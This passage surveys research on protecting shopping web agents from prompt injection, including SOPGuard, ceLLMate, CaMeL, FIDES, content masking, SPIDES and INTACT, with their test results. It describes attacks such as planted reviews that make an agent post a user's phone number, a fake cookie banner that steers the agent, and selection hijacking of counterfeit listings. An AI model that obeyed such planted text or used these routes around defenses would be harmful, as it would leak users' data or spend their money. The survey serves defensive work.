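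SOPGuard labels the data an agent reads with its origin and passes the label on to anything the agent writes from that data. Before the agent types labeled data into a page with a different origin, SOPGuard asks the user. In the researchers' tests, SOPGuard eliminated unauthorized transfers and added 2% to 6% to the running time, without significantly reducing the number of tasks completed.

An attacker can avoid this check by planting a review with instructions for the agent to post the user's phone number as a public review on the same shop. The data never leaves its origin, so SOPGuard does not prompt the user.

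### Checking network requests instead of clicks

The rule "spend at most $25" is hard to apply to clicks because a click's effect depends on the page. Blocking particular actions doesn't work well either. Meng, Feng and colleagues (2025) found in *ceLLMate* that an agent forbidden to open a site directly could reach it through a search engine.

Their system, ceLLMate, checks the requests that the browser sends to websites. However the agent reaches the checkout, the browser has to send the shop a request that places the order. The check works as follows:

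1. The website publishes an "agent sitemap", which translates requests into named actions such as viewing the cart or placing an order.
2. The site's developers or another trusted party write rules for those actions, such as a maximum purchase amount.
3. A language model selects the rules that fit the user's request and fills in the amounts. It sees the request and the rules but no web pages.
4. The user confirms the selection.
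5. A browser extension blocks any request that the selected rules do not permit.

For the T-shirt, the selected rules would let the agent view and fill the cart and place an order of up to $25. Meng and colleagues note that a price limit alone isn't enough, because an agent limited to $50 per order could check out two $49 carts. Their system can therefore count requests and permit only one order.

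The order request may not contain the price. On Amazon, the total appears only on the page, so ceLLMate reads it there and stores it until the agent places the order. The total could change in the meantime, so ceLLMate slows the agent down to keep its copy current. A full solution needs the shop's help, for example by disabling the checkout button while the total updates.

To test enforcement, Meng and colleagues assumed an attacker already controlled the agent. They scripted 12 attacks on GitLab, a site for managing software projects, including deleting a project and stealing access tokens. In each case, the user had asked only for a comment or an upvote on an issue. ceLLMate blocked all 12. A test of 11 page visits took 7% to 15% longer with the extension running.

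The result confirms that the enforcement works, but all 12 attacks required actions that the rules didn't allow. ceLLMate doesn't check what a permitted comment contains or whether a hostile page prompted a permitted request. It would block the purchase of the $400 jacket but not of a $24 T-shirt from the wrong seller, unless the shop also offered a rule that named the product.

### A plan made before reading the page

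Simon Willison proposed the dual-model pattern, which Chrome's critic partly follows, in 2023. A quarantined model reads untrusted content but has no tools, and a privileged model chooses the actions without seeing that content. The privileged model refers to the quarantined model's findings by variable name, so it can pass them on without reading them.

Google DeepMind's CaMeL (2025) turns this pattern into a program. The privileged model writes the whole plan from the user's request, in a restricted form of the programming language Python, and an interpreter runs it. In simplified form, the plan for the T-shirt might be:

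page = open the shop's page for the Harbour T-shirt

price = ask the quarantined model for the price in blue, size M

if price ≤ 25, order one to the saved address

The planted review cannot add a line that sends the address elsewhere, because the plan existed before any model read the review. This property is called control-flow integrity. But the review could make the quarantined model report a price of $20 for a shirt that costs $40, and the interpreter would then place the order.

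CaMeL therefore also labels each value with where it came from and who may receive it. The interpreter checks these labels against a policy before it uses a tool. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) contrasts this with an ordinary sandbox. If a sandbox permits email, a hijacked agent can still send secrets in a plausible message, whereas CaMeL can block a particular message because of where its contents came from.

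### How FIDES differs from CaMeL

Microsoft's FIDES also uses a quarantined model and labels, but its planner chooses one action at a time instead of writing the whole plan in advance (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025, *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*). The planner sees the trusted results of earlier actions, while FIDES replaces untrusted results with variables. The planner can therefore react to the shop's own message that size M is sold out, but the reviews stay hidden from it.

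The labels follow simple rules. Let I(v) be the integrity of a value v, either trusted or untrusted, and let R(v) be the set of parties who may receive it. If the agent combines a and b into c, then

I(c) = trusted only if I(a) and I(b) are both trusted

R(c) = R(a) ∩ R(b)

If the shop and the courier may both receive the user's address but only the shop may see past orders, a message containing the address and past orders may go only to the shop. FIDES can also require that a consequential action, such as a payment, be based only on trusted information.

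The planner sometimes needs information from a hidden review. If it opens the variable that holds the review, its context becomes untrusted, and the rules can then block the payment. It can instead send the quarantined model a question with a restricted answer, such as whether reviewers find the shirt small. A policy may accept a yes or no because one bit is too little to carry an instruction.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents that use tools for office work, travel, banking and Slack messaging. With GPT-4o, 152 attacks succeeded against a plain agent, 21 against FIDES with its rules turned off, and none with the rules on. Hiding text without rules about actions therefore didn't stop every attack. The labels were unusually good, however, because the researchers marked a field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it. A developer labeling a real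 system doesn't know where attacks will appear.

The rules also prevent the agent from completing many tasks. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed when there was no attack, and how many tasks had steps that depended on data the agent had to read.

| Setting | Plain agent | FIDES with rules | Tasks whose steps depend on data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0 | 59.0 | 5.0 |
| Travel | 70.0 | 41.0 | 10.0 |
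| Banking | 98.8 | 52.5 | 43.8 |
| Slack | 93.3 | 47.6 | 42.9 |

Banking and Slack, which had the most tasks of this kind, lost the most. Some losses came from the model rather than the rules, because GPT-4o often misused the variables. With OpenAI's o1, a stronger model at the time, the share of travel tasks completed rose from 41% to 68%.

### CaMeL on a screen

CaMeL's planner works well with named tools such as "send email", but a web agent has to act on a screen the planner is not allowed to see. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planner write steps for many possible screens in advance. The plan might include closing a cookie banner, searching again if a product doesn't appear and checking that the right page has opened. At each step, a quarantined model looks at the screen and reports where a button is or whether a condition holds.

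These plans averaged about 40 branches, compared with fewer than four for AgentDojo tasks. The researchers tested them on OSWorld, a benchmark of computer tasks, using 109 tasks that an agent running Claude Sonnet 4.5 could complete without the protection. With the protection, the agent completed 28.4% of them on the first attempt and 56.9% on at least one of five attempts. The higher figure has little relevance to shopping, because an agent cannot place five orders and keep the best one.

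A version based on FIDES was about as successful on a smaller set of tasks, but it used 29.6 times as many tokens as an unprotected agent. The CaMeL version used 1.88 times as many, because it called the planner only once.

Foerster and colleagues also found an attack, which they call branch steering, that control-flow integrity doesn't prevent. An advertisement imitates a cookie banner, which the plan already has a step for closing. The quarantined model finds the fake banner, and the agent clicks it and lands on the attacker's site. Control-flow integrity doesn't prevent this because the attacker changes what an existing step does without adding a new one. Checking the page's code and asking other models for a second opinion did not reliably stop such attacks.

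A check on network requests could help here because it would block the attacker's site whatever the banner looked like. But if the banner led to another product at the permitted shop, both protections might let the click through.

### Hiding reviews but showing the rest of the page

Newer designs let the planner see most of the page. *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) replaces comments, reviews and similar regions with labeled placeholders. The T-shirt agent sees the product, the price, the buttons, and a box marked "review" where the attacker's text would be. If it needs information from the review, a quarantined model answers with a number, a date, a yes or no, or a choice from a list.

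On ten websites that the researchers built, masking preserved the agents' success rates but raised the cost per task by 5% to 84%. About 15% of tasks became cheaper, perhaps because the agent had less clutter to read. None of the attacks in a strengthened version of the WASP benchmark succeeded.

*SPIDES* (Zverev, Kim and colleagues, October 2026) combines masking with the kind of labels FIDES uses. Website owners label parts of their pages, and the user keeps a list of sites whose owners they trust. On a trusted site, a click might use the user's account, so SPIDES permits it only if no untrusted text has influenced the agent, and otherwise asks the user. The agent could order the T-shirt without interruption as long as it left the reviews hidden.

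Zverev and colleagues compared several designs on 28 linked websites with 56 harmless tasks and 56 attacks. They assumed the worst case, in which an attacker dictates the output of any model that has read untrusted text. With five recent models, no attack succeeded against SPIDES. Between 4.6% and 6.8% of attacks succeeded against masking alone, and between 53.2% and 73.2% succeeded against SOPGuard. SPIDES completed 67.1% to 86.1% of the harmless tasks, depending on the model.

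The 0% depends on the user as well as the rules. SPIDES asked for an average of 1.84 approvals per completed task, and the researchers assumed an ideal user who always recognizes an unsafe request. People missed most of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's approval study, so real users would probably approve some attacks.

INTACT, the system in *What It Is, Not What It Says*, works without labels from website owners. It shows the model one page element at a time and lets it act only on that element. A review that tells the agent to click a different T-shirt's "Buy" button has no effect, because the model can't act on that button while it is reading the review. INTACT also asks the user before acting on anything from a third party. In the paper's tests, 12.8% of attacks got past the planner, but they only led to requests for the user's consent.

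With this isolation, planning takes 83.2 seconds per task, compared with 2.5 for a planner that sees the whole page, although running the calls in parallel could save most of that time. The model also cannot compare elements, so it could not find the cheapest of several T-shirts.

The table summarizes these results. The tests differ too much to rank the results, except where the last column cites the comparison by Zverev and colleagues.

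| Design | What it restricts | Attacks that succeeded in its own tests | In the SPIDES comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOPGuard | Data moving between sites | 0% | 53.2–73.2% |
| ceLLMate | Requests to websites | 0 of 12 | not tested |
| Content masking | Text the planner can read | 0% | 4.6–6.8% |
| INTACT | What each page element can cause | 12.8%, as consent requests | not tested |
| SPIDES | Text, actions and data | 0% | 0% |

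### Harm within the permitted rights

The poor copy of the T-shirt remains a problem for all of these designs. Suppose the shop is a marketplace and an attacker lists a counterfeit as "Harbour T-shirt, blue, M" for $24. Buying it requires the same rights as buying the real one. The attacker doesn't need to hijack the agent with a review, and the order stays within the limits on the site, the price and the number of purchases.

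Masking can reduce this risk if it treats sellers' listings as untrusted, but the agent still has to choose one. In an attack that Nikolić and colleagues call selection hijacking, the quarantined model wrongly identifies the attacker's item as the one the user wants. The attack works even though the model can return only a number or a choice from a list.

Restricting the answer limits how much information an attacker can pass on, but not how much harm that information can do. Choosing among 64 listings takes only six bits, which are far too few to carry an instruction but enough to select a counterfeit product. Giving the agent narrower permission would help more. If the user supplies the exact product number and seller, the agent no longer has to choose.

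### Tasks whose steps depend on the page

Users often want an agent because they don't yet know exactly what to buy. Costa and colleagues define this difference formally. Let S(d) be the set of action sequences that complete a task when the available data is d. The task is data-independent if

⋂ S(d) ≠ ∅, taken over every possible d

For some tasks, at least one sequence of actions works whatever the data turns out to be. Putting a known T-shirt in the basket comes close to being such a task. Buying the T-shirt whose reviewers are happiest with the fit is not one, because the right purchase depends on text that strangers wrote.

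For such a task, the designer has to either let untrusted text influence the purchase or ask the user. Nikolić and colleagues ask the quarantined model about each review separately, which at least prevents one planted review from changing how the model reads the others. An attacker would then have to write many fake reviews to change the overall result, just as they would to mislead a human shopper.

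A task like "Follow the instructions on the shop's returns page" is harder to limit, because the steps come from the page and a plan written in advance cannot contain them. Limits on sites and amounts still apply, but they have to be loose enough to allow whatever the page might reasonably require.

### Who writes the policy?

The information needed for a policy on buying the T-shirt is split between the user, who knows the product and the price limit, and the shop's developers, who know which network request places an order. Meng and colleagues use a language model to connect the two, so a mistake by that model could give the agent too much authority.

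In tests of ceLLMate on 149 shopping tasks, each of three models chose the correct rules for 144 to 148 of them. On the 32 tasks that also required values such as a price limit, the models got everything right in 26 to 31. If a model entered $250 instead of $25, ceLLMate would enforce the wrong limit, though the confirmation step gives the user a chance to notice the mistake. The model chooses the rules before reading any page, so an attacker's page cannot influence the choice.

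Labels can also be wrong. Nikolić and colleagues marked all the untrusted regions by hand with only 15 to 30 rules per site. When they had a language model find these regions from the page's structure, it missed about 7% of the types of untrusted element on Booking.com, 11% on GitLab and none on Reddit. According to *What It Is, Not What It Says*, a single mislabeled element raised attack success against masking from 0% to 6%, close to the 8% for a prompting-based defense.

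SPIDES treats unlabeled content on a trusted site as trusted, which is a risky default. If a shop adds a new review box and forgets to label it, a planted review in that box goes straight to the planner.

Designs that rely on website owners work only if those owners take part. Meng and colleagues argue that shops want to protect their customers and already maintain similar security files. Nikolić and colleagues add that about 3,000 domains receive half of all internet traffic, so a fairly small number of owners could cover much of what people do online. But *What It Is, Not What It Says* notes that websites have been slow to adopt even established protections. A shop's interests can also differ from its customers', for example when it earns money from sponsored listings that it would have to mark as untrusted.

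A browser company can enforce some limits without waiting for websites to change, such as a list of permitted sites and a pause before payment. These limits still allow the agent to do more than it needs to buy a T-shirt, but they keep the user's bank and email out of reach while it shops.
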